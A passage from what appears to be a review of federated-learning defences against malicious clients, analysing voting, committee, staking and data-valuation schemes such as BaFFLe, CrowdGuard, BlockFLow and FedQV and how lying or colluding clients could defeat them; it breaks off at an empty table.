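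In practice, most clients have too little validation data for the theorem to be informative. In the FEMNIST experiments, clients had about 207 validation images on average. For a validation set of that size, with losses between 0 and 1 and *p* = 0.95, the appendix's formula gives an η of about 0.2. With *L* again ten times α, γ = 0.4 and a list of two, ε is then at least 20, although no loss can exceed 1. The theorem is more useful for showing what progress depends on than for guaranteeing progress in a system of this size.

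List size had a milder effect in experiments. Liu and colleagues tested lists of two to five models on FEMNIST with 60% of clients malicious, using two attacks and both voting methods. Accuracy stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 for logistic regression and between 0.72 and 0.75 for a neural network. Longer lists mostly made results more consistent between runs, and after 1,500 rounds their slower training had not clearly reduced accuracy.

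### Accuracy with a malicious majority

The main experiments compare LiD-FL with four ways of merging updates: plain averaging, a coordinate-wise median, a geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) and an average taken after limiting the length of each update. The table shows LiD-FL's range of accuracy across six types of harmful update when it uses the shortest permitted list. The last column takes the lowest accuracy of each competing rule and gives the highest of these.

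| Data and model | Malicious clients | LiD-FL | Best competing rule, lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, logistic regression | 40% | 0.57–0.58 | 0.24 |
| FEMNIST, logistic regression | 60% | 0.55–0.57 | 0.02 |
| FEMNIST, logistic regression | 80% | 0.49–0.55 | 0.01 |
| FEMNIST, neural network | 40% | 0.74–0.76 | 0.05 |
| FEMNIST, neural network | 60% | 0.71–0.73 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | 60% | 0.50–0.53 | 0.09 |

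LiD-FL lost little accuracy as the share of attackers rose from 40% to 80%. The other rules collapsed at 60% and above, as expected, since they all need an honest majority. The comparison leaves out FLTrust, a 2021 defence that can handle a malicious majority if the server has a small clean dataset, because Liu and colleagues assume the server has no data. *FedGuard* (2025) is a later defence for federations with a malicious majority.

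LiD-FL did worse than simpler rules against weak attacks. When 60% of clients sent random noise, it reached 0.51 accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.57 to 0.63 for the other four. LiD-FL trains on one client's update at a time, so it doesn't use what the others could contribute. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues had every client send an update, grouped similar updates and used the average of one randomly chosen group. The better of two versions raised the lowest accuracy on FEMNIST from 0.55 to 0.58 for logistic regression and from 0.71 to 0.74 for the neural network.

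The table omits the neural network's results with 80% malicious clients because the published figures look unreliable. For three of the four competing rules, the 80% figures exactly match the 60% figures under all six attacks, including the standard deviations. Four of LiD-FL's six results are also identical. Runs with 28 attackers instead of 21 would be very unlikely to reproduce so many numbers to two decimal places, so a copying error seems likely.

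All of LiD-FL's published accuracies are also for the best model on the final list, which Liu and colleagues identified by averaging each model's test accuracy over all clients. This fairly tests whether a good model survived, but a real server facing a malicious majority couldn't identify that model the same way, because most of the accuracies clients reported to it might be false.

### What LiD-FL depends on

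The experiments, like the theorem, use similar data for all clients. With varied data, honest clients would disagree more, and a list of two can tolerate only two stray votes among 14. Liu and colleagues name varied data as a problem for future work. *CARVY-FL* (2026) addresses an extreme form of it, in which different types of client hold entirely separate classes, but doesn't deal with clients that lie about which model is best. Its attackers manipulate their model updates, and the system takes a plurality vote each time it makes a prediction.

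Choosing *q* also requires a lower limit on the honest fraction, and fake identities can undermine any such limit. If an attacker with 21 of 35 clients adds nine more identities, it has 30 votes. It can put 15 on each of the two rivals and push a model that all 14 honest clients support off the list. Training would then have to continue from the two models that the attacker kept. A longer list would have prevented this, but the attacker could overcome it by adding more identities.

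Voting also adds communication. With 35 clients and a list of two, the server sends 105 model copies for each vote, while only one client trains. That is 157,500 downloads over 1,500 rounds. Clients could cut the total to about 52,500 by storing the models they already have and downloading only the new one. 2PRASHB needs two downloads per client for each vote, but every client's update contributes to training.

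LiD-FL leaves the final choice to each client, which tests the models on the list with its own data and uses one it finds acceptable. This is easy if one model has an accuracy of 0.57 and the other 0.02, but much harder if the attackers have kept a backdoored model on the list that performs normally on clean data. A client with few or no labelled examples has little to base the choice on.

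## Accept-or-reject votes by clients and committees

In an accept-or-reject vote, clients judge whether a new model or update is fit to use. If they reject a new global model, the server keeps the old one. The vote has only two options, so honest votes can't split over several good candidates as they can in a plurality vote. If a round produces only a bad model and the voters recognise it, the round wastes time but does no lasting harm.

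### Setting the rejection threshold

Malicious evaluators can cause two kinds of error. They can vote down a good model, so that the server discards a round of honest training. If they do this every round, training stops. They can also vote for a bad model, which the server will accept if too few honest evaluators object.

Suppose *n* evaluators vote, *n*_M of them lie, and the server discards the model if at least *q* of them reject it. The liars can block a good model on their own if they have *q* votes, so *q* must be larger than *n*_M. When the model is bad, only the *n* − *n*_M honest evaluators will reject it, so *q* can't be larger than that. Together, these conditions give

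$$n_M < q \le n - n_M$$

A suitable threshold *q* exists only if fewer than half of the evaluators lie. With ten evaluators, *q* can be anything from 4 to 7 if three lie, but no value works if five lie.

These conditions assume that honest evaluators are always right. If up to *a* of them may reject a good model and up to *m* may miss a bad one, *q* has to be larger than *n*_M + *a* and no larger than *n* − *n*_M − *m*. This is possible only if

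$$a + m \le n - 2n_M - 1$$

Each additional liar therefore uses up room for two honest mistakes. The table shows the effect for ten evaluators.

| Liars among ten evaluators | Possible thresholds | Honest mistakes allowed for (*a* + *m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 to 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 to 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 1 |

The threshold *q* divides this allowance between missed detections and false alarms. With two liars and *q* = 3, the server still rejects a bad model if five of the eight honest evaluators miss it, but a single false alarm is enough to block a good one. With *q* = 8, the server still accepts a good model after five false alarms, but a single missed detection lets a bad one through. A low threshold is better if a hidden backdoor would be worse than a wasted round, though it also makes training easier to halt.

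If the server accepts a model unless it receives *q* rejections, an evaluator that doesn't reply, such as an offline phone, has the same effect as a malicious one that approves every model.

### BaFFLe and changes in class errors

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses such a vote to detect backdoors. It works with secure aggregation, which prevents the server from inspecting individual updates, so the clients judge the merged global model instead. In each round of the experiments, the server picks ten validating clients at random. It sends each of them the new model and the last 21 accepted ones, which takes about 200 MB without compression.

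Each validating client runs the models on its own data and calculates two error rates for every class: the share of its examples that belong to the class but get a wrong label, and the share that the model wrongly assigns to the class. The client then calculates the change in each rate from one model to the next. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per round.

In normal training, these changes are similar from round to round. A new backdoor tends to disturb the errors for one or a few classes, even on images without the trigger. The client uses a standard statistic called the local outlier factor to measure how isolated the latest changes are from earlier ones. If the result is higher than the average for the last few accepted models, the client votes to reject the new model.

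The main tests used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and FEMNIST with 3,550. A single malicious client sent an update designed to replace the global model with a backdoored one. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. None of the validating clients had such images.

With a threshold of five rejections out of ten, the clients caught every backdoor on both datasets once the model had stabilised. They wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of the clean models on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. A server that tested the CIFAR-10 models on its own small dataset also caught every backdoor but wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of the clean models.

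Detection depended a good deal on how many past model changes clients compared. With 10 instead of 20, they missed every attack on FEMNIST. With 30, they missed up to 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

Andreina and colleagues also tried an attacker who adjusted the backdoored model until it passed the test on the attacker's own data. The clients missed 11% of these attacks under one division of the data and none under two others. Having clients do the checking helps because the attacker can't tell how the model will behave on data the attacker has never seen.

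The reported experiments include no lying voters. Andreina and colleagues instead calculate how many liars the vote could tolerate. In the worst case, about five of ten honest validators missed an adjusted backdoor. If a share ρ of honest validators miss it, the remaining ones outnumber the liars as long as

$$(1-\rho)(n-n_M) > n_M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n_M < \frac{(1-\rho)\,n}{2-\rho}$$

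For ten validators, the limit is 3.33 liars when ρ is 0.5 and 3.75 when it is 0.4.

Counting whole votes lowers the limit at ρ = 0.5 to two liars. With three liars, the threshold has to be at least four, but only three or four of the seven honest validators would reject a backdoored model, so some backdoors would get through. With two liars, four honest validators would reject the model, so a threshold of three or four would work. However, the paper recommends a threshold of five to seven for CIFAR-10, based on its tests without liars. At five, even one liar could let such a backdoor through, because only four of the nine honest validators might reject it.

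The calculation also leaves out false alarms. An earlier formula in the same paper assumes that honest validators are wrong about good models as often as about bad ones. By that formula, ten validators could tolerate one liar if 40% of the honest ones were wrong, and none if half were wrong. These limits are probably too pessimistic, since false alarms were rare in the experiments, but lowering the threshold to cope with liars would make false alarms more of a problem.

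BaFFLe did worse in a later comparison in *CrowdGuard*, even leaving false votes aside. The attackers trained their backdoored models to stay close to normal ones, and the backdoor worked on 80% of the inputs meant to trigger it despite BaFFLe. That test began at round 100 and allowed 30 rounds without attacks, whereas Andreina and colleagues waited at least 500 rounds before switching on the defence. Part of the difference may therefore come from using BaFFLe on a less mature model.

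### Making voters stake tokens

*Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* replaces the central server with a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls. In each round, randomly chosen clients called proposers train the model, and other randomly chosen clients vote on the merged result. Voters approve it if its score on their own data satisfies

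$$s_t \ge (1-\epsilon)\,s_{t-1}$$

where *s* is a measure such as accuracy and ε is 0.05 in the experiments. A model that scores up to 5% lower than the previous one therefore passes. A majority decides, and a tie counts as rejection.

If voters accept any new model that loses less than 5% of the previous model's accuracy, an attacker could exploit this allowance even when all voters are honest. A model that loses just under 5% of its accuracy in each of ten rounds would pass every vote and end up with about 60% of its original accuracy. Comparing each new model with the best one accepted so far would prevent these losses from accumulating.

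Proposers and voters must stake a fixed number of tokens before they act. If the voters reject the new model, all its proposers lose their stakes, including the honest ones. Voters in the minority lose their stakes to the majority. A client that can no longer pay its stake has to leave the system.

The paper argues that a rational client therefore has no reason to vote dishonestly. Let γ be a voter's stake and *r* the share of voters who lie. If *r* is below one half, each liar loses γ. If it is above one half, the liars share the honest voters' stakes, and each gains γ(1 − *r*)/*r*. The paper averages over all values of *r* from 0 to 1:

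$$\mathcal{R}=\int_0^{0.5}(-\gamma)\,dr+\int_{0.5}^{1}\frac{1-r}{r}\,\gamma\,dr=(\ln 2-1)\,\gamma\approx-0.31\,\gamma$$

On average, a client that votes falsely loses about 31% of its stake. This average treats every share of liars as equally likely, so liars have a majority half of the time, even though the paper assumes that fewer than half of all clients are malicious. With a large panel and an honest majority that votes correctly, a liar would lose its whole stake almost every time.

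On smaller panels, liars will sometimes have a majority by chance. Colluding clients could lie only on those panels and vote honestly on the others, where they would lose nothing. If they make up 60% of a panel, each of them gains two thirds of a stake by lying. The proof excludes this strategy by counting malicious clients as honest whenever they vote honestly. It also assumes that attackers care about their tokens, but someone who wants to ruin a competitor's model may be willing to lose them.

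A simulation tested false votes with 50 clients, each starting with 64 tokens. In each round, 10% of the clients trained and the other 90% voted. All proposers were honest, so the liars could only try to block good models. With stakes from 2 to 32 tokens, the liars ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds. This roughly matches the rules, since a client with the smallest stake can lose 32 votes, which takes about 36 rounds if it votes in 90% of them. The paper reports the liars' tokens for this test but not the model's accuracy.

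In the later accuracy experiments, malicious clients poison their updates but vote honestly, because the paper takes the theorem and this simulation to rule out false votes. When 40% of clients were malicious, the system predicted loan defaults with 0.955 accuracy, compared with 0.709 for plain federated averaging and 0.975 without attackers. On chest X-rays with varied data, it scored 0.673 on a measure of how well a model separates sick from healthy patients, compared with 0.483 for plain averaging and 0.695 without attackers. These results show that honest votes can filter out poisoned models quite well.

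Larger stakes drive malicious proposers out sooner. When many clients are malicious, larger stakes also drive honest proposers out sooner, because everyone who trained in a rejected round loses stake.

### Choosing a committee from the middle

A small committee can judge updates on behalf of all clients, which reduces communication, but the system must then keep malicious clients from taking over the committee. In *A Decentralized Federated Learning Framework via Committee Mechanism with Convergence Guarantee*, Che, Li and colleagues (2021) choose each new committee from the clients whose updates the old committee has just scored.

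Committee members also train the model on their own data and compare other clients' gradients with their own. The closer a gradient is to the members' gradients, the higher its score. With *C* members, client *k* gets the score

$$P_k=\frac{1}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert g_k-g_c\rVert^2}$$

where *g*_k is the client's gradient and *g*_c is a member's. When attacks are expected, the committee merges only the gradients with the highest scores, usually the top 40%. The clients in the middle of the ranking become the next committee.

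Poisoned gradients should rank near the bottom, so choosing new committee members from the middle keeps most attackers out. Choosing the top clients would also keep them out, but those clients resemble the current committee most closely. If they always took over, the randomly picked first committee would determine the direction of training from then on, and clients with unusual data would rarely have their updates accepted or get a seat.

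The size of the committee affects how many attackers get seats. In the main experiments, 40% of the active clients are on the committee and the other 60% train. With 100 active clients, the next committee would consist of the clients ranked 11th to 50th of the 60 that trained. If all malicious clients ranked at the bottom, some would get a seat once there were more than ten of them, and they would have a majority once there were more than 30. With a committee of ten, the seats would go to the clients ranked 41st to 50th of 90, and attackers would get a seat only if there were more than 40 of them.

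Che and colleagues argue that attacks become pointless as long as honest members outnumber malicious ones. But the score depends on an average of squared distances, and a member can claim any distance. Suppose there are nine honest members and one liar, and that each honest member finds a squared distance of 1 for honest updates and 10 for poisoned ones. The liar reports scores that correspond to squared distances of 100 for honest updates and almost 0 for poisoned ones. The averages are then 10.9 for honest updates and about 9 for poisoned ones, so the poisoned updates rank higher. One liar can also use this method to decide who ends up in the middle of the ranking and joins the next committee.

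After the scoring, a randomly chosen member proposes the list of accepted clients, the others check it against their own lists, and a majority has to agree. This consensus step wouldn't catch the false scores, because all members calculate their lists from the same broadcast scores and the protocol doesn't have them recompute each other's scores. Taking the median distance instead of the average would limit the liar's influence. The committee scheme from 2020 described earlier already gives each update its median score.

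The experiments test poisoned gradients and don't describe deliberate false scoring. The attackers shrank their gradients, replaced them with zeros or reversed them. With 10% of clients malicious, the system reached higher accuracy than a coordinate-wise median, a trimmed mean and two versions of Krum.

Che and colleagues also counted the malicious clients on the committee as the malicious share rose from 10% to 50%. A few malicious members improved the model, but too many sharply reduced its accuracy. The researchers attribute the improvement to the malicious members' extreme scores, which made all honest updates look about equally good while poisoned updates still scored much lower. The committee therefore chose more evenly among honest clients, including those with unusual data. This would explain the improvement, but only if malicious members scored poisoned updates poorly, which deliberate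 liars would not do.

Choosing committee members from the middle also does not stop a client that trains honestly to get a seat, because it looks like any other client until it scores someone else's update.

### Comparing whole voting records

When clients judge each update separately, the server can drop the poisoned ones and keep the rest, whereas BaFFLe throws away the whole round. But sending clients each other's models creates a privacy risk, because a model can reveal information about its training data.

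Zhao and colleagues proposed an early version of such client-side detection in 2019. According to *CrowdGuard*, clients in their system measure the accuracy of other clients' models on local data, and the system adds noise to the models to protect privacy. Clients also report how many examples of each class they have, so that the server can choose suitable evaluators for each model. A malicious client could presumably lie about these numbers to influence which models it evaluates.

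Accuracy tests can miss backdoors. *CrowdGuard* tested this defence on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, nine of them malicious. The backdoor worked every time, while the model's ordinary accuracy was 61.2%, close to the 62.0% reached without an attack.

In *CrowdGuard*, each client runs every other client's model on its own data and measures how much the output of every layer, not just the last, differs from the global model's. It compares these differences with those for its own model, which it assumes to be clean. If statistical tests show a suspicious pattern, the client sorts the models into two groups and marks the smaller group as poisoned. It repeats this until the tests show no more suspicious patterns, then sends the server an accept-or-reject vote for each model.

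The server could count these votes separately for each model, but when many clients lie, a few mistakes by honest clients can change the result. In the earlier example from *CrowdGuard* with 49% malicious clients, each poisoned model in a federation of 100 clients would receive 51 honest rejections and 49 false approvals, so a single honest mistake would produce a tie.

The server therefore compares entire voting records in two steps:

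1. It sorts the records into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller group.
2. Among the remaining records, it finds the one that occurs most often and follows it for every model.

In the example, the honest clients reject 49 models that the liars approve. The client that made one mistake differs from the other honest clients on one model and from the liars on 48, so it ends up in the honest group. The server discards the 49 false records. Of the remaining 51, 50 are identical and correct, so the mistake has no effect.

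Comparing whole voting records works well against liars whose records look very different from the honest ones. Liars can do better by copying the honest votes on every model except one. If an honest client then makes a mistake on that same model, its record is identical to theirs, and there are 50 records on each side. With two such mistakes, the liars' version has 51 records and wins. Against this attack, comparing whole records is no better than counting votes for each model. However, the attackers get only one poisoned model accepted this way, instead of 49.

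*CrowdGuard* also uses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. Each client evaluates the models inside one of these areas, and the server merges them inside its own. Before sending any models, each side checks that the other is running the right code. The models therefore stay private, and an evaluator can't change the program that produces its votes.

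However, the hardware can't check whether the data is genuine. A malicious client can influence the result by feeding the program mislabelled or otherwise manipulated examples. The client also trained the program's reference model. Producing a particular false record this way is harder than writing it down directly, but *CrowdGuard* acknowledges that the hardware protects only the secrecy of the models, not the integrity of the votes. The paper assumes that the hardware is secure and doesn't consider known attacks that extract secrets from it. Evaluating 20 models took 29.5 seconds on protected hardware, compared with 18.1 seconds on an ordinary processor.

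In its experiments, *CrowdGuard* correctly identified every poisoned and every clean model under almost all conditions, including a test with 49 malicious clients out of 100. The one exception was the first round of training from a random starting model, when it accepted all the clients' models. The backdoor had no effect in that round, and the defence detected the attackers from the next round on.

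### Whether malicious clients also cast false votes

A test in which malicious clients only poison their updates shows how well honest evaluators recognise a bad model, but not what happens when those clients also vote for it.

| System | What evaluators judge | How the system decides | False votes in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaFFLe | The new global model | Rejects it after a set number of rejections | None reported; tolerance calculated |
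| Blockchain voting with stakes | The new global model | Majority vote | Yes, but only against good models; honest votes in the accuracy tests |
| Che and colleagues | Each client's gradient | Average squared distance from the committee's gradients | Malicious members on the committee, but no deliberate false scores described |
| *CrowdGuard* | Each client's model | Most common record in the larger group | Not stated for the main results; an appendix covers tests of how to combine votes |

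The 2020 committee scheme did test false scores, but only together with poisoned updates.

In the system with stakes, false votes could change the accuracy results considerably. When 40% of its 50 clients are malicious, about 18 of the 45 voters in each round are liars. Blocking a model takes 23 rejections, so a poisoned model gets through if five of the 27 honest voters miss it. Five honest voters who wrongly reject a good model would likewise be enough to block it. The stakes should eventually remove the liars, but with small stakes this could take dozens of rounds.

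## Penalising dishonest evaluators and checking their reports

A selection rule can limit the effect of a false report, but a client whose lie fails usually loses nothing unless the server penalises it, and it can try again in the next round. To impose a penalty, the server needs an estimate of what an honest report would have looked like, which most systems get from the other clients' reports. The server can instead check clients against something they don't control, such as its own test data.

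### BlockFLow's penalty for outlying scores

Mugunthan, Rahman and Kagal (2020), in *BlockFLow*, put the scoring rules in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Each client deposits a bond when it joins. In every round it trains a model and scores all the other clients' models between 0 and 1 on its own data. Clients submit their scores in encrypted form and reveal them only after the deadline, so they can't copy each other's scores unless they collude. The contract then works as follows:

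1. It takes the median of the scores for each model.
2. It measures the distance *t* between each evaluator's score for a model and that model's median, and converts the distance into a quality figure:

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{0.5-t}{0.5+t}\right)$$

3. It gives each evaluator its lowest quality figure over all the models.
4. It rescales the model medians and the evaluators' figures, so that the best client has 1 on each.
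5. It gives each client the lower of its two results as an overall score.

The overall score decides how much of its bond a client gets back and how much weight its model should have in the next average. The penalty grows with the distance between an evaluator's score and the median, unlike in the blockchain voting scheme described earlier, where a voter in the minority loses its whole stake. An evaluator whose score is 0.05 from the median gets 0.82 for that evaluation. At a distance of 0.4 it gets 0.11, and at 0.5 or more it gets nothing. A client that is within 0.05 of the median on 48 models but 0.4 away on one gets 0.11 before rescaling, even if its own model is the best.

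That penalises honest clients with unusual data. In the earlier example, a poor model scores 1.00 on 40% of honest evaluators and 0.50 on the rest. Its median score is 0.50, so the 40% who truthfully report 1.00 are 0.50 away from it. They lose their share of the money, and their own models get no weight in the average.

Small datasets cause a milder version of the same problem. With 50 test examples, an accuracy of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.05. If the errors were independent, the largest error for a client scoring 50 models would typically be about 0.12, giving the client a score of 0.61. With 1,000 examples, its score would be about 0.89. This may partly explain why clients with larger datasets tended to get higher scores in a test with 50 clients (a correlation above 0.9). Mugunthan and colleagues count that as a success because they want to reward clients with more data.

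The penalty also misses careful liars, because their reports help set the median from which the contract measures their distance. Suppose 20 of 100 evaluators lie, and the honest scores for a model are spread evenly over a band 0.20 wide. If all the liars report a score 0.025 above the centre of the band, the median moves to that score. The liars' distance is then almost zero, while an honest evaluator at the bottom of the band is 0.125 away and gets 0.60. The liars have to guess where the median will land, but scores from earlier rounds are public on the blockchain, and they would still get 0.92 if they missed by 0.02.

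A client can also lie slightly without penalty, because only the lower of its two results counts. If its model's rescaled score is 0.8, the scores it reports can be up to 0.055 from the median for every model without penalty.

Mugunthan and colleagues argue that fabricating scores is never the best strategy as long as liars are a minority. Their experiment tested only a blatant lie, in which colluding clients gave each other's models perfect scores. The colluders' models got higher medians, but their evaluation penalties outweighed this gain and left them with clearly lower overall scores than honest clients. The 50 clients trained logistic-regression models on two standard tabular datasets, one of them census data. No client had data that differed in kind from the others'.

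If most clients lie, the penalty falls on the honest ones. Suppose 51 of 100 clients report 1.00 for their own group's models and 0.00 for all others. Those scores become the medians, so the liars' distance from the median is zero. An honest client that gives another honest client's model 0.85 is 0.85 from the median and gets nothing. The liars then get all the money and all the weight. BlockFLow admits only approved accounts, partly to keep an attacker from reaching a majority with fake ones.

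Scoring every model also requires many evaluations, 2,450 per round for 50 clients. Mugunthan and colleagues suggest assigning a few random evaluators to each model, but some of these groups would have a dishonest majority by chance.

### FedQV's limited budget of votes

In quadratic voting, each voter has a budget of credits and spends the square of the number of votes they cast, so three votes use nine credits. *FEDQV* (Chu and Laoutaris, 2024) uses this method to decide how much weight each client's update gets. Each client reports the size of its dataset and the cosine similarity between its newly trained model and the previous global model, rather than voting on which model is best. The similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to 1 when the two sets of parameters point in nearly the same direction.

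The server rescales the similarities in each round so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A client whose rescaled similarity *s* lies between 0.2 and 0.8 gets

$$v=\sqrt{\min\big(|D|\,(1-\ln s),\ B\big)}$$

votes, where |D| is the size of its dataset and *B* its remaining budget. The budget starts at 30 and falls by *v*² each time. Clients outside the range get no votes in that round and lose some of their budget. The server keeps the budgets and the votes secret, so that clients can't work out which report would give them the most influence. (If |D| were the raw number of examples, a client with 600 images would spend its entire budget in one round, so the experiments presumably use a rescaled size.)

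Taking the square root gives clients less reason to overstate how much data they have. A client that claims four times its true amount gets at most twice the votes, whereas a plain weighted average would give it four times the weight. But the square root also makes fake identities more useful. If a client splits its data equally among four accounts, each account gets half the client's original votes, so together they have twice as many votes and four budgets instead of one.

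A single client gains little by lying about similarity, because its votes vary by a factor of at most 1.46 within the permitted range. Two liars can do far more by exploiting the rescaling. Suppose eight honest clients report similarities between 0.90 and 0.98, and two liars report −1 and 0. After rescaling, the honest clients are all above 0.95, so they get no votes. The liar that reported 0 is at about 0.51 and gets all the votes. This follows from the published formula, and keeping budgets secret does not prevent it.

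Honest clients also suffer when nobody lies. The lowest similarity in each round always becomes 0 and the highest always becomes 1, so at least two of the ten participants go without votes. The penalty depends on the logarithm of *s*, which is minus infinity at zero, so the client with the lowest similarity would lose its whole budget, even though it may only have unusual data.

Chu and Laoutaris prove that FedQV is "truthful", meaning that no client does better by misstating its votes. In the proof, a client's payoff is what it gains from voting minus the credits it spends. An attacker that wants to ruin the model doesn't weigh its gains against credits like this. The theorem also gives the server no way to check a reported similarity. The server could calculate the similarities itself, but Chu and Laoutaris prefer to leave this to the clients for privacy reasons.

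In the main experiments, 30% of clients were malicious. The table compares two attacks. In the first, each attacker reports the similarity of a clean model and then sends a poisoned one. In the second, designed against FedQV, the attackers manipulate both the similarity and the model. Each pair of numbers gives the accuracy of plain averaging, followed by that of FedQV.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
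|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a clean model, poisoned update ("Krum" attack) | 11%, 98% | 10%, 79% | 10%, 53% | 5%, 52% |
| Both manipulated together | 71%, 57% | 36%, 62% | 10%, 11% | 22%, 44% |

FedQV did very well against the first attack but much worse against the second. On CIFAR-10 it was hardly better than guessing, and on MNIST it did worse than plain averaging, though the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

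Chu and Laoutaris also add a reputation score, which the server calculates from each client's updates. Clients above a threshold get a larger budget, and those below it get no votes. When half of the clients were malicious, this improved robustness by at least 26% against two attacks that had defeated the basic version. However, the server has to see individual updates to calculate reputations, which gives up some of the privacy that FedQV was designed to protect.

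### Scores that clients can't give themselves

Even clients that want a good global model have a reason to lie if their payment depends on how much they contributed to it. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, study clients that train honestly but exaggerate afterwards. The server uses secure aggregation, so it sees only the model before a round, M₀, and the model after it, M. A common measure of client *i*'s contribution is how much worse the new model would be without its update, Uᵢ:

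$$v(M)-v(M-U_i)$$

where *v* is a model's performance on a test set that all clients share. Only client *i* knows Uᵢ, so nobody else can repeat the calculation. The client reports its own mark, and it can report whatever it likes.

The "Everybody-Else" score leaves the client's report out of its own mark. Each client *j* instead measures how much all the others contributed together:

$$r_j=\big[v(M)-v(M_0+U_j)\big]+\big[v(M-U_j)-v(M_0)\big]$$

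The first bracket is what the others add to *j*'s update, and the second is what they achieve without it. Client *i*'s raw score is the sum of everyone else's *r*. Client *i* belongs to every group that the others measure, so this sum partly reflects *i*'s contribution. The server then rescales the raw scores so they add up to the new model's value.

In an example with three clients, A, B and C, their data adds 0, 1 and 2 units of value. They report 6, 4 and 2, so their raw scores are 6, 8 and 10, which become 0.75, 1 and 1.25 after rescaling to a total of 3. The scores rank the clients correctly, but A gets a quarter of the total for contributing nothing. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept this to prevent self-evaluation.

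The rescaling lets A raise its own score. If A reports 0 instead of 6, its raw score stays at 6, but the others' fall to 2 and 4. After rescaling, A gets 1.5, twice what it got by being honest. The paper concludes that clients can't influence their own scores, which is true only of the raw scores. It acknowledges that a client can lower everyone else's scores, but when the total is fixed, doing so raises the client's own. The gain is smaller in larger groups. If six clients would all honestly report the same figure, a client that reports zero instead raises its share from 16.7% to 20%, and one that reports the negative of the true figure raises it to 25%.

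Paying clients by raw score would remove this incentive, though the payments would no longer add up to a fixed budget. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest detecting anomalies or replacing the sum with a median. On brain scans divided among six clients, they calculated that any one client contributed between 13% and 31% of another client's score. They assume that clients don't collude or create fake identities.

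When clients report truthfully, the Everybody-Else scores are quite accurate. The benchmark was the Shapley value, which averages what a client adds to every possible group of the others. It is widely regarded as fair, but calculating it requires access to individual updates, and the number of evaluations doubles with each extra client. With nine clients and four image datasets, the Everybody-Else ranking had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.95 with an approximation of the Shapley ranking. The correlation for the self-reported measure was only 0.55 to 0.82, even though no client cheated.

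### Cheating while the server measures

Clients can also manipulate the Shapley value, even if the server tests every model itself. To value each part of the data, the server has the clients retrain the model on many different subsets. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a client can cheat during this retraining without reporting any false score.

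Suppose a client owns two blocks of data and the full model has an accuracy of 0.80. To value the first block, the server retrains without it. If the client is honest, the accuracy falls to 0.78, so the block is worth 0.02. But the client still takes part in the retraining with its second block, and if it deliberately corrupts that block, the accuracy may fall to 0.60. The first block then seems to be worth 0.20. The final model is unharmed because the server trained it before the valuation began.

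When a good result for a subset would raise the attacker's Shapley value, it trains on all its data instead of the part the server asked for. When a bad result would help, it corrupts the data. The server could hide which subset it is testing, but the attacker can still estimate whether a good or bad result is likely to help.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on seven tasks with three clients, one of them malicious. On average, the attacker's Shapley value rose by 77% and its leave-one-out value (the measure in the example) by 97%. These are symmetric percentage changes, usually defined as the change divided by the average of the old and new values. Under that definition, a 77% rise more than doubles the value. When the server used the inflated Shapley values to choose future training data, the resulting model performed about 5% to 8% worse on average, depending on the selection method.

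Their alternative, Truth-Shapley, first values each client as a whole:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|N|-|C|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all clients, *C* is a group that doesn't include *i*, and *v* is the performance of a model trained on a group's complete data. Client *i* takes part only in the first term inside the brackets, where a better model raises its value. A worse model in the second term would also raise its value, but the client can't interfere there. A second Shapley calculation divides the client's value among its blocks.

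Truth-Shapley makes honesty the best strategy in expectation if each client believes that its full, true dataset would produce the best model. A client that has withheld better data could still use it during the valuation, and one that wants to damage the model has no reason to care what value it receives. In the experiments, the attacker's Truth-Shapley value didn't change at all. This is limited evidence that the method prevents cheating, because the attack improves a model by using the client's full dataset, which Truth-Shapley requires anyway. When nobody cheated, choosing data by Truth-Shapley worked about as well as choosing it by the ordinary Shapley value.

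### Test data held by the server

When the server chooses between finished models using its own test data, the result depends on how accurate its test is. Let δ be the test's largest error on any candidate. The chosen model may score up to δ too high and the best model up to δ too low, so the chosen model is at most 2δ worse than the best one, however many clients lie. With 1,000 representative examples, an accuracy of 0.90 has a standard error of about one percentage point.

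*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* applies the same argument to clients' updates. If the server adopts the update with the lowest loss on its own data, the true loss of the new model exceeds the honest clients' average by at most 2δ. In practice, the server uses a standard clustering algorithm to split the updates into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, then averages all the updates in the low-loss group.

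With five of ten clients malicious, loss-based clustering gave about 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each of three attacks, compared with 67% without an attack. Plain averaging fell to between 2% and 32%. Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to each other, did equally well on CIFAR-10. But with mislabelled training data, it fell to about 50% on MNIST, where loss-based clustering kept 98%. All clients had similar data in these tests.

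*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to clients whose data differ. The server ranks the updates by loss and starts with the best one. It then adds the next-best update to the average as long as this lowers the average's loss on the server's own data, and stops at the first update that doesn't. If the loss goes from 0.40 to 0.36 to 0.35 and then rises to 0.39, the server averages the first three updates. It doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious.

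The table shows FedGreed's accuracy when eight of ten clients mislabelled their data, next to the best of five other rules.

| Dataset | FedGreed, mildly varied data | Best other rule | FedGreed, strongly varied data | Best other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
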